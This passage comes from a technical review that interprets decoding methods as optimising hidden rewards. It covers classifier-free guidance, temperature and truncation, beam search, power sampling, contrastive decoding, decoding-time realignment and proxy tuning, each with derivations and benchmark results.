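| As above, with a lower aesthetic request | 75 | 5.24 | 1.18 |

Conditioning on the aesthetic score alone gave the highest aesthetic score of these models but badly lowered the other scores. Conditioning on seven rewards made this conflict much less severe but did not remove it. When Dufour and colleagues lowered the requested aesthetic score from the maximum to 0.625 of the maximum, GenEval rose from 68 to 75. A user can make this change without retraining, whereas doing so would be difficult with a model trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of the seven rewards. The baseline has no reward inputs, so the comparison measures the combined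 effect of conditioning and guidance.

The paper's theorem says that MIRO's guidance samples from a tilted distribution whose reward is the log-odds of the highest scores against the lowest. Besides the usual gap between guided sampling and its target, the reward itself is a problem. The scoring models compute their scores from the image and caption, so a finished image either has the highest scores or does not. Every image that the high-score model ought to produce therefore has the same infinite log-odds. CFGRL's yes/no label has the same problem. The log-odds are finite and informative only for noisy images, whose final scores are still uncertain, so any effect of w must come from those intermediate steps or from errors in the network.

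### Rewards chosen after training

In all these methods, developers decide what to score before training. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, let the user write a new reward afterwards. Their language model writes molecules as strings of characters and has learned to produce molecules with requested properties, such as a given weight or solubility. If y is a list of properties and r(y) the user's reward, the expected reward after choosing a particular next token is

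Q(token) = Σ r(y) · p(y | text so far) · p(token | y, text so far) / p(token | text so far)

where the sum runs over all possible lists of properties. The final ratio is the one that CFG uses, with y as the condition. In principle, a model that can write molecules to order therefore already contains the information needed to look ahead, whatever the reward.

The practical method approximates this sum by averaging the logarithms of the ratios, instead of the ratios themselves, over a small random sample of property lists from real molecules. It also ignores how the text so far changes the likely properties. Peysakhovich and Berman justify the logarithms with an inequality that makes the average a lower bound, but this inequality needs positive weights. In the experiments they standardise the rewards, which gives negative weights to lists with below-average rewards, so the bound no longer applies.

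Standardising is useful, though, because it makes the weights add up to zero. The unconditional prediction then cancels out of the guidance term, which becomes a contrast between the properties the user wants and those the user does not want. Suppose the sample contains one good list with weight 1 and one bad list with weight −1. If a token has probability 0.3 given the good list and 0.1 given the bad one, a strength of 2 adds log 3 to its logit. Zhou and Levine make the same kind of comparison between high and low advantages.

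Peysakhovich and Berman tested 24 rewards on a model with 600 million parameters. On their scale, 0 is the average reward of the unguided model and 1 is the reward for the best list of properties they could identify. They compared guidance with reinforcement learning, which they tuned separately for each reward, and with requesting the best list.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, 2 property lists | 0.16 | 0.17 |
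| Guidance, 8 lists | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance, 64 lists | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Requesting the best list | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Guidance with 64 lists came close to the median reward of long reinforcement learning while keeping the molecules varied. However, it needs a separate prediction for every list at every token, so it saves on training but takes much more computation to sample. Reinforcement learning has a higher mean partly because, on a few rewards, it found molecules quite unlike the training data, with scores as high as 2.84. The researchers leave open whether this is legitimate optimisation or exploitation of the reward.

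Requesting the best properties directly usually scored higher than guidance, for example 1.23 against 0.21 for large ring-shaped molecules. The direct request failed when the best properties rarely occur together. For a reward that favours drug-like molecules with little attraction to fat, it scored −0.14, worse than the unguided model, while guidance with 64 lists of properties scored 0.59. Guidance is therefore most useful when the user knows which trade-offs are acceptable but not which combinations of properties the model can produce.

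## Temperature, truncation and beam search

Temperature, truncation (which removes unlikely tokens) and beam search (which looks for a text with a high overall probability) need only one prediction, whereas the guidance methods described so far compare at least two. The natural candidate for a hidden reward is therefore the model's log-probability, log p(x), where x is a complete text and the prompt is fixed. This reward depends only on the model, so anyone can calculate it without looking at how a sampler behaves.

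### The power distribution

Putting r(x) = log p(x) into the formula for the tilted distribution gives

q⋆(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(log p(x)/β) = p(x)^(1 + 1/β)

Raising the probability of every complete text to a power α > 1 and renormalising gives the distribution that maximises expected log-probability with a KL penalty, of weight β = 1/(α − 1), for diverging from the original model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) derives this optimum, which later papers call the power distribution. With α = 4, β is 1/3, and a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. As α increases, the average log-probability rises at a rate equal to its variance, so it never falls. As α tends to infinity, only the most probable text remains.

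Huang and colleagues use the word "sharpening" for any shift towards outputs that the model rates highly. They suggest that sharpening can improve answers because language models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known efficient method always works.

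### Cooling one token at a time

Sampling at temperature τ raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and renormalises before drawing the token. A temperature of 0.5 squares the next-token probabilities, but this is not equivalent to sampling from the power distribution with α = 2, because temperature sampling renormalises at every token and the power distribution renormalises once, over complete texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that the two differ and describes equating them as a common misconception.

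Suppose a model starts its text with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4). Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Each text that starts with A has a probability of 0.06, and the single text that starts with B has a probability of 0.4. The power distribution with exponent 2 squares the probability of each whole text and renormalises. The texts that start with A get a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the text that starts with B gets 0.4² = 0.16, so B has a probability of 0.16/0.196 = 0.816. Sampling at temperature 0.5 instead squares the probability of each token and renormalises at each step, so B has a probability of 0.4²/(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.308. The ten endings that can follow A remain equally likely.

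| | Starts with A | Starts with B | Average log-probability | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.600 | 0.400 | −2.05 | −2.05 |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 0.184 | 0.816 | −1.26 | −1.63 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.308 | −2.23 | −2.25 |

Lowering the token temperature reduces the average log-probability, the reward it was supposed to raise, and the penalised objective also falls below the original model's. Lowering it further makes the results worse. At temperature zero the sampler always chooses A, and the average log-probability drops to −2.81, even though the text that starts with B is by far the most probable. The example therefore refutes both the distribution claim and a general improvement claim for ordinary temperature with log-probability as the reward.

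Karan and Du attribute the difference to the order of two operations. The power distribution raises the probability of each possible future to the power α and then adds the results, while temperature adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power α. Guided diffusion misses its target for a similar reason, but with half-finished images instead of half-finished texts. Sampling from the power distribution one token at a time would require multiplying each token's low-temperature probability by Σ p(ending | token)^α, summed over all possible endings. In the example, this factor is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. For real texts, the sum has far too many terms to compute.

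We can also work out which reward temperature sampling does fit. Let Zₖ be the sum of all the next-token probabilities at position k after raising them to the power α = 1/τ. Cooling multiplies the probability of a text by p(x)^(α−1) and divides it by every Zₖ along the way. The fitted reward with β = 1/(α − 1) is therefore

log p(x) + Σ Hₖ, with Hₖ = −log Zₖ/(α − 1)

Hₖ is the Rényi entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, which equals log n when n tokens are equally likely. Temperature sampling favours probable texts but adds a bonus for passing through uncertain positions. B's text has a log-probability 1.90 higher than A's, but the bonus after A is log 10 = 2.30, which is more than that difference. The entropy generally changes with α, so this reward doesn't meet the requirement that the same reward work at every strength.

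### Truncation

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of removing unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each position. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

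Rescaling preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining tokens, so truncation acts as a constraint. The rescaled distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any distribution that excludes the discarded tokens. The equivalent reward is zero for every permitted token and minus infinity for every other token, for any β. Truncation does not guarantee a more probable text either. In the example, a nucleus threshold of 0.5 removes B and lowers the average log-probability to −2.81.

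Even the description as a constraint is only approximate for a whole text, because the sampler rescales the remaining probabilities at every token. If top-k discards half of the probability at some position, every text that continues with one of the kept tokens becomes twice as likely. Nucleus sampling limits this distortion, since a threshold of 0.95 can raise a text's probability by at most about 5 per cent per token.

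Truncation is meant to avoid the model's mistakes. Holtzman and colleagues blame incoherent text on an unreliable tail of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but have too much combined probability. If bad tokens have a combined probability of 2 per cent at every position, a 200-token passage has less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding them all. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution. This resembles the explanation of image guidance as error correction, and it does not include log-probability as a goal.

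A fixed k is a crude way to find the tail because the number of reasonable next words can range from one to hundreds, depending on the preceding phrase. A small k makes the text bland where many words are reasonable, and a large k admits errors where only one is. Nucleus sampling adjusts the number of candidates to the model's confidence.

### Beam search

Beam search comes closer to maximising log-probability. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, and this number is called the beam width. At each step it extends every partial text with each possible token and keeps the most probable results. Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding. In the example, greedy decoding chooses A and ends with a text of probability 0.06, while a beam of width 2 keeps both first tokens and finds the text of probability 0.4. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable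 text if that text has a probability above one half.

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) show in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* that wider beams produce worse translations, although they should produce better ones if log-probability were the right reward. They cite a finding by Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) that exact search for the most probable translation returns an empty text in more than half of cases. This happens because every extra token lowers the probability. A good translation of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a probability of about 1 in 44,000, so exact search would instead return an empty translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

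Meister and colleagues tested beam search on English-to-French translation using the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation. The score was 36.42 with a beam width of 5, and it fell to 32.83 with a width of 100 and 14.66 with a width of 500. Narrow beams work well partly because they fail to find the text to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Meister and colleagues ask which objective beam search does maximise. They subtract a penalty, or regulariser, from the log-probability:

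log p(x) − λ · R(x)

Let uₖ be the surprisal of token k, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. For greedy decoding, R is the sum of the squared differences between each uₖ and the lowest surprisal available at that position. As λ approaches infinity, the highest-scoring text is the greedy one. A similar penalty on sets of texts gives beam search.

These theorems alone explain little, because the penalties penalise every departure from what the algorithm would do. Anyone could write such a penalty for any deterministic algorithm, just as every sampler has a fitted reward. Regularisers that do not refer to beam search provide better evidence. One example is the sum of squared surprisals, which penalises one large surprisal more than many small ones. In the translation example, the empty text has a single surprisal of 9.21, which squares to 84.8. The squares for the 30-token translation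 add up to 3.8, so the translation scores better than the empty text whenever λ is above about 0.02.

BLEU stayed above 35 even at a beam width of 500 with regularisers of this kind, or with the common practice of dividing log-probability by length. Meister and colleagues link the improvement to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. Translations with more even surprisals had higher BLEU scores, but the two regularisers that measure only evenness performed worst. The benefit may therefore come mainly from avoiding very surprising tokens, such as an immediate end-of-text token.

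### High probability and open-ended text

Stories and articles don't have to express a given meaning, as translations do, so the search can go further wrong. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, to generate 5,000 continuations of web pages with each method. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, which is lower for more probable text. It also gives the share of passages that ended in a loop, repeating a phrase at least three times. The last column, HUSE, combines people's ratings with the model's probabilities and is higher when the text is harder to distinguish from human writing.

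| | Perplexity | Ending in a loop (%) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94 | – |
| Unmodified sampling | 22.73 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

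Lower temperature did raise the average log-probability per token here, so the two-token example is possible but not typical of this model. But the most probable texts were the worst. Each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely, so a search for high probability gets stuck in a loop. Wider beams looped less, largely because their texts were shorter, and at widths of 64 or more the most probable option found was to stop immediately.

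The two best methods come close to the perplexity of human text, and Holtzman and colleagues argue that this should be the aim. They mixed in 10 per cent of the untruncated distribution when computing HUSE scores for truncated sampling, so those scores should be read with some caution. Without this, the scores were close to zero, because truncation gives most tokens zero probability.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human writing is never as predictable as it could be because people avoid stating the obvious. There is also a purely statistical reason why even a perfect model of human writing could have a most probable text that looks nothing like human writing. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, yet almost nobody would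 ever see it, because there are vastly more sequences with such a mix. According to *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (2024), Eikema and Aziz (2020) likewise blame the search for the most probable output and consider the training objective sound.

### Log-probability as a reward for reasoning

Log-probability works better for questions with a correct answer. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and found that correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every combination of model and task they examined. Drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one always beat ordinary sampling, but beat greedy decoding only in some cases. Accuracy sometimes fell as they drew more answers. This happened when the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative, or when the rule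 picked short answers that left out the reasoning.

Karan and Du tried to sample from the power distribution itself, with α = 4. Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block it attempts ten revisions, each time rewriting everything from a random position onwards. It accepts each revision with a probability that depends on the likelihoods of the old and new versions. With unlimited revisions, the results would follow the power distribution exactly.

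They compared this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. The GRPO versions were trained on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

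| | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, science | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

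Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics on the Qwen model and beat it in programming, without training or access to correct answers. Its answers were also more varied than the GRPO model's, so a set of several was more likely to include a correct one. However, it had to generate nearly nine times as many tokens.

The Phi results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO barely improved Phi's mathematics and made its programming worse. Ordinary low-temperature sampling also accounts for most of the gain in mathematics, with 19.4 of the 25.2 points on Qwen and 7.8 of the 10.8 on Phi.

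Karan and Du's sampler did less well in later tests on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and to problems from AIME, a demanding mathematics competition. The sampler solved 13.75 per cent of the 2025 problems, against 13.33 for greedy decoding, and 10.00 per cent of the problems from 2022 to 2024, against 11.11. Its answers ended in repetition more often than those from ordinary sampling (13.1 per cent against 6.7) and more often lacked a final answer (22.4 per cent against 12.2). Probable text fails in the same ways in open-ended writing.

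### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that most of the gains do not depend on reaching the power distribution. When Karan and Du's sampler rewrites a long passage, the log-probability typically changes by tens of units, and a change of 20 corresponds to a probability ratio of nearly 500 million. The sampler therefore almost always accepts a more likely version and rejects a less likely one, whatever the value of α. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, add that the sampler wastes many revisions on positions where the next token is nearly certain.

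*Power-SMC* (2026) replaces revision with sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many candidate texts in parallel. Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, show that sampling at temperature 1/α is the best way to draw the next token without looking ahead. Multiplying the text's weight by Zₖ then removes exactly the bonus for uncertainty that temperature introduces. *Power-SMC* reports running 7 to 40 times as fast as Karan and Du's method, with equal or better accuracy in 13 of 16 settings. But Talwar and colleagues found that a few candidates quickly acquire most of the weight. In a run with 64 candidates, the effective number fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and the final texts shared only six distinct beginnings.

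They therefore compared it with a simpler rule, which generates 16 texts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, copies the four most probable and drops the rest. They also trained models directly on the log-probability reward with a KL penalty, to get closer to the true power distribution. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with α = 4. The instruct models had already been trained to follow instructions.

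| | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | Phi-3.5-mini, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Copying the most probable texts | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Training on log-probability | Collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

The simple rule reproduced nearly all of Power-SMC's gain on mathematics. However, it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower than Power-SMC on science questions, so the two methods are not interchangeable.

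Training gave the best result on the instruct version of Qwen, but made the base version produce very short answers. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the reward, log-probability, which favours short texts just as it favours empty translations. They suggest that instruction training protects a model by teaching it a suitable length. If they are right, log-probability is easy to over-optimise, and the approximate samplers avoid the problem because they do not fully reach their target.

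Potraghloo and colleagues had more success by training a model on the weighted outputs of a sequential Monte Carlo sampler. They adjusted the weights so that stopping early gave a text no advantage, and added a term that kept each next-token prediction close to the original model's at temperature 1/α. With the same starting model and number of training steps, their method scored 3.8 points higher than GRPO on MATH500 and 5.4 points higher on AIME, without using correct answers. The standard error of such differences is about 2.9 points. Training lasted only 300 steps, so this is not a comparison with reinforcement learning at full strength. They also found that GRPO learned nothing from questions on which all its sampled answers received the same reward.

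Because their method produces an ordinary model, Potraghloo and colleagues could estimate how much it had been sharpened by comparing its next-token probabilities with those of the original. The sampler's target exponent was α = 4, but the estimated exponent was between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on the weight of the added term. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came with much less sharpening than the target.

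## Contrasting two language models during decoding

Many decoding methods compare the predictions of two language models, or of one model with two prompts. They add a multiple of the difference to the logits of a base model:

guided logits = z_base + k · (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z⁺ comes from a favoured model, z⁻ from a disfavoured one, and k is the strength. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so after the text s the next token a has probability

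q(a | s) ∝ p_base(a | s) · [p⁺(a | s)/p⁻(a | s)]ᵏ

For a single token, this is exactly the tilted distribution for the reward log(p⁺/p⁻), with the base model as the reference and β = 1/k. The methods differ in their choice of models:

| Method | Base | Favoured | Disfavoured | Limit on departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG for text | Model with the prompt | Model with the prompt | Same model without it | KL penalty |
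| Expert steering | General model | Model of desirable text | Model of undesirable text | KL penalty |
| Decoding-time realignment | Untuned model | Tuned model | Untuned model | KL penalty |
| Proxy tuning, emulated fine-tuning | Large untuned model | Small tuned model | Small untuned model | KL penalty |
| Contrastive decoding | None | Large model | Small model | Hard cut-off |

These methods impose a KL penalty implicitly, by multiplying the base model's probabilities instead of replacing them. *DExperts* (2021) defines the expert version, in which the favoured model might be trained on polite text and the disfavoured one on toxic text. The implied reward measures how much more a text resembles the good examples than the bad ones.

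### With and without the prompt

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, apply CFG to ordinary language models. The model needs no special training, because it can already continue a text whose beginning is missing. In the notation used for images, the guided logits are

z(a | c, s) + w · [z(a | c, s) − z(a | s)]

and the implied reward is again log p(x | c) − log p(x). A user can also replace the missing prompt with a negative prompt, such as a chatbot's default instructions. The reward then measures how clearly the text follows the new instructions instead of the default ones.

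Sanchez and colleagues tested 15 models on nine benchmarks with w = 0.5. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) rose for every model, from 73.6 to 81.3 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Every model got worse at working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). On general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), the smallest models improved, but all four LLaMA models got worse, and the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 56.0 to 52.7 per cent.

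The implied reward offers one possible explanation for the TriviaQA result, since it penalises answers that are common whatever the question. Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1948 Olympics, and the model gives these probabilities:

| | London (correct) | Helsinki |
|---|---|---|
| With the question | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Without it | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Ratio | 22.5 | 300 |
| Relative weight, w = 0.5 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

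Guidance makes Helsinki, the wrong answer, more than twice as likely as the right one, because Helsinki is a rarer word and so is stronger evidence that the question is about the Olympics.

Stronger guidance also hurt performance on longer tasks. A small programming model solved 11.0 per cent of problems on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8 per cent at w = 0.1 and 8.6 per cent at w = 1. With 100 attempts per problem, every guidance strength lowered the success rate, because the model never solved some problems that it occasionally solved without guidance. When models reasoned step by step about mathematics, strong guidance still produced answers in a valid format, but fewer were correct.

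The best evidence for the method concerns instructions about style. Sanchez and colleagues gave a chatbot instructions such as to answer sadly or enthusiastically, and used its default instructions as the negative prompt. In a blind comparison with 611 votes, people judged the guided answer better at following the instruction 75 per cent of the time at w = 2, with no loss of relevance to the user's question. The votes were spread across several guidance strengths, so the result for each strength is based on far fewer than 611.

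Sanchez and colleagues expected CFG to act like instruction tuning, which also makes a model attend to its prompt. Both made next-token predictions more certain, but they mostly favoured different tokens, so the researchers rejected their hypothesis. A reward for text that indicates what the prompt was is therefore a poor substitute for the reward a model learns through instruction tuning.

### A large model minus a small one

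Small language models repeat themselves and wander off the topic more often than large ones. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, use this difference as a reward:

log p_large(x) − log p_small(x)

Beam search with a width of 5 looks for the continuation with the highest total score. No base model's probabilities enter the score, so there is no KL penalty. Instead, the search may use a token only if the large model assigns it at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely token at that position. Each token's log-probability under the large model is therefore at most log 10 ≈ 2.30 below that of the greedy choice.

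The reward corrects a failing of log-probability. Averaged per token on Wikipedia text, the two measures rank three kinds of continuation differently:

| | Log-probability | Large minus small |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive text | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| Sampled text | −2.93 | 0.59 |
| Human text | −3.20 | 0.62 |

But maximising the contrast without the cut-off produces nonsense. In one case, the token "NetMessage" had the highest contrast, 10.6, although the large model gave it a probability of only 3 in a billion. The small model gave it an even lower probability, 8 in 100 trillion. Removing the cut-off reduced MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.92 to 0.01.

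A KL penalty would have excluded "NetMessage" only at low strengths. With the large model as the base, a sensible token might have a probability of 0.1 and be ten times as likely under the large model as under the small one. The relative weights of "NetMessage" and this token would be about 0.0001 and 1 at k = 1, but about 160,000 and 100 at k = 3. The penalty is larger for less probable tokens, but a large enough ratio can always outweigh it, whereas a hard cut-off excludes the token at any strength. Peysakhovich and Berman use both the penalty and a cut-off in their molecule experiments, permitting only tokens from the unguided model's 0.95 nucleus because ratios become unreliable when the denominator is small.

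In open-ended writing with the cut-off in place, human judges preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency, averaged over two models and three kinds of text. Searching for the highest contrast also worked better than sampling in proportion to it, with a MAUVE score of 0.92 against 0.85. The small model received only the last token of the prompt in these experiments, so the reward combined the effect of model size with something like CFG's reward.

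The choice of the disfavoured model matters, as it did for autoguidance in images. A simple model that looks at only three tokens at a time works poorly, with a MAUVE score of 0.73. Li, Holtzman and colleagues explain that its mistakes are too unlike the large model's. In summarisation, subtracting a small model gave worse results than ordinary beam search. They attribute this to the fact that the small model's most probable summaries are already good.

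### Token ratios as advantages

A tuned model and its base allow a more precise test, because theory predicts what their token ratios should mean. Let π be the tilted distribution for a reward r(x) on complete texts, with base model p and coefficient β. For an unfinished text s, define the value

V(s) = β log E_p[exp(r(x)/β) | s]

where the average runs over all the ways the base model might finish s. This value exceeds the ordinary average reward, because the tuned model will steer towards the better endings. For a finished text it equals the reward.

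Write sa for the text after adding token a. All the texts that begin with sa have a combined tilted weight of p(a | s)·exp(V(sa)/β), relative to exp(V(s)/β) for all those that begin with s. Dividing gives

π(a | s) = p(a | s) · exp([V(sa) − V(s)]/β)

and therefore

β log [π(a | s)/p(a | s)] = V(sa) − V(s)

The right side is the token's advantage, with V in place of the ordinary average reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives this equation in a form that also allows rewards for individual tokens. The equation explains how DPO can identify a single bad word even though it learns from comparisons of whole answers. The researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced errors in the salary and the level of seniority. The token ratios of a DPO-trained model picked out both errors. This was an illustration with hand-picked changes, and the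 paper calls for larger studies.

Summing the same equation over a whole text shows that using beam search to find the highest log π(x) under a tuned model also means searching for the highest r(x) + β log p(x). In a test on 256 prompts, a beam width of 5 improved the win rate of DPO-trained summarisers by 10 to 15 per cent compared with greedy decoding. Wider beams made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues interpret as over-optimisation.

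Adding the ratio to its own base model at k = 1 gives exactly π at every token. This is true of any tuned model, so it is not evidence of a hidden reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, rely on this fact when they apply the formula to models tuned without reinforcement learning. Testing the reward interpretation requires changing the strength or the base model.

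### Changing the strength

Multiplying the ratio by k is meant to imitate a model tuned with the smaller penalty β/k. In the true optimum, the factor for token a would be proportional to

E_p[exp(k·r(x)/β) | sa]

but the scaled ratio supplies

( E_p[exp(r(x)/β) | sa] )ᵏ

As in low-temperature sampling, the averaging comes before the power. If the rewards that can follow a token have a bell-shaped distribution with variance σ², the logarithm of the true factor is larger by

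k(k − 1)·σ²/(2β²)

An error that is the same for every token disappears when the probabilities are normalised, so the error matters when some tokens leave the outcome much more uncertain than others. The error also grows quickly with k. The multiplier of σ²/β² is −0.125 at k = 0.5, 1 at k = 2 and 45 at k = 10, so weakening a tuned model is much safer than strengthening it.

For example, suppose a chatbot can begin with a stock reply, which always earns a reward of log 3, or attempt a full answer, which earns log 4 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The base model chooses each opening half the time and gets half its attempts right. With β = 1, the results are:

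| k | Attempts, true optimum | Attempts, scaled ratio | Average reward, true optimum | Average reward, scaled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 48% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 55% | 37% | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 90% | 14% | 1.36 | 1.14 |

At k = 10, the model would finish nearly every attempt correctly, so it should almost always attempt an answer. But the ratio for the first token comes from a model that still got a fifth of its attempts wrong. Scaling exaggerates that model's tendency to avoid attempts, and raising k from 3 to 10 lowers the average reward.

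### Comparison with retrained models

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, tested this approximation directly. They call the strength λ, which is k here, and combine the logits as

k · z_tuned + (1 − k) · z_untuned

They proved that the corresponding formula for whole texts is exact, and presented the token-by-token version as an approximation. They then trained separate models at several values of β/k and compared them with the scaled models.

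In a controlled test, the reward was 0 for summaries within a set range of lengths and −1 for all others. Scaled and retrained models earned similar rewards and produced summaries of similar length. The summaries got worse as the reward rose, so decoding-time realignment also reproduced the over-optimisation.

The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers tuned one model with β = 0.1 and tried six strengths from k = 0.5 to k = 10. Another language model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. Scaled and retrained models had similar win rates, even above k = 1, and the results of both showed that the original penalty had been too strong.

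The results were less favourable on a second measure, which checked whether each model gave a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. The scaled and retrained models agreed at low k, but the gap widened as k increased, as the derivation predicts. Similar win rates therefore support the improvement claim, but they do not show that the two methods produce the same distribution.

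Very high strengths also damaged the language. At k = 10, a chatbot asked how to make a fake credit card still refused but ran words together. Another model, tuned to rewrite arguments without inventing anything, copied them word for word at k = 5 and inserted stray characters. Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend using the method to find a promising β and then retraining at that value. Retraining also avoids the doubled time and memory of running two models for every token. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the combined logits.

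### Moving the ratio to a larger model

Tuning a small model is cheaper than tuning a large one. Emulated fine-tuning therefore takes the ratio from a small pair of models and applies it to a large untuned model:

z_large + (z_small tuned − z_small untuned)

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula, which it calls proxy tuning. The implied reward is higher for text that tuning made the small model more likely to produce, and the reference is the large model.

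The error again arises in the value function, because the correct factor for a token averages exp(r(x)/β) over the large model's endings, while the transferred ratio averages it over the small model's. The two give the same next-token distribution only if they are proportional across all possible next tokens. Suppose that in the chatbot example the large model gets 90 per cent of its attempts right. At k = 1 it should then make an attempt 55 per cent of the time, but with the small model's ratio it still does so only 45 per cent of the time. The error is largest for tokens that begin something the large model can finish and the small one cannot, such as a difficult calculation.

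Liu, Han and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models, using the tuned and untuned 7-billion-parameter versions to steer the untuned 70-billion one. The table shows percentages. For the last two rows, they used a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in programming.

| | Untuned 70B | Tuned 7B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Directly tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
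| Arithmetic word problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Truthfulness, written answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Writing Python functions | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Data-science programming | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Proxy tuning reportedly closed 88 per cent of the average gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70-billion-parameter models on the general tests, including one for avoiding toxic text. This figure overstates how well the tuning transfers, because the tuned 7-billion-parameter model closes about three quarters of the same gap on its own. It can do so because the untuned 70-billion-parameter model rarely answers the question.

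Mitchell and colleagues use a stricter scale that starts from the small tuned model. On this scale, emulated fine-tuning achieved nearly 70 per cent of the large tuned model's gain in factual accuracy, as judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three model families and two question sets. For the arithmetic results in the table, the equivalent figure is 31 per cent.

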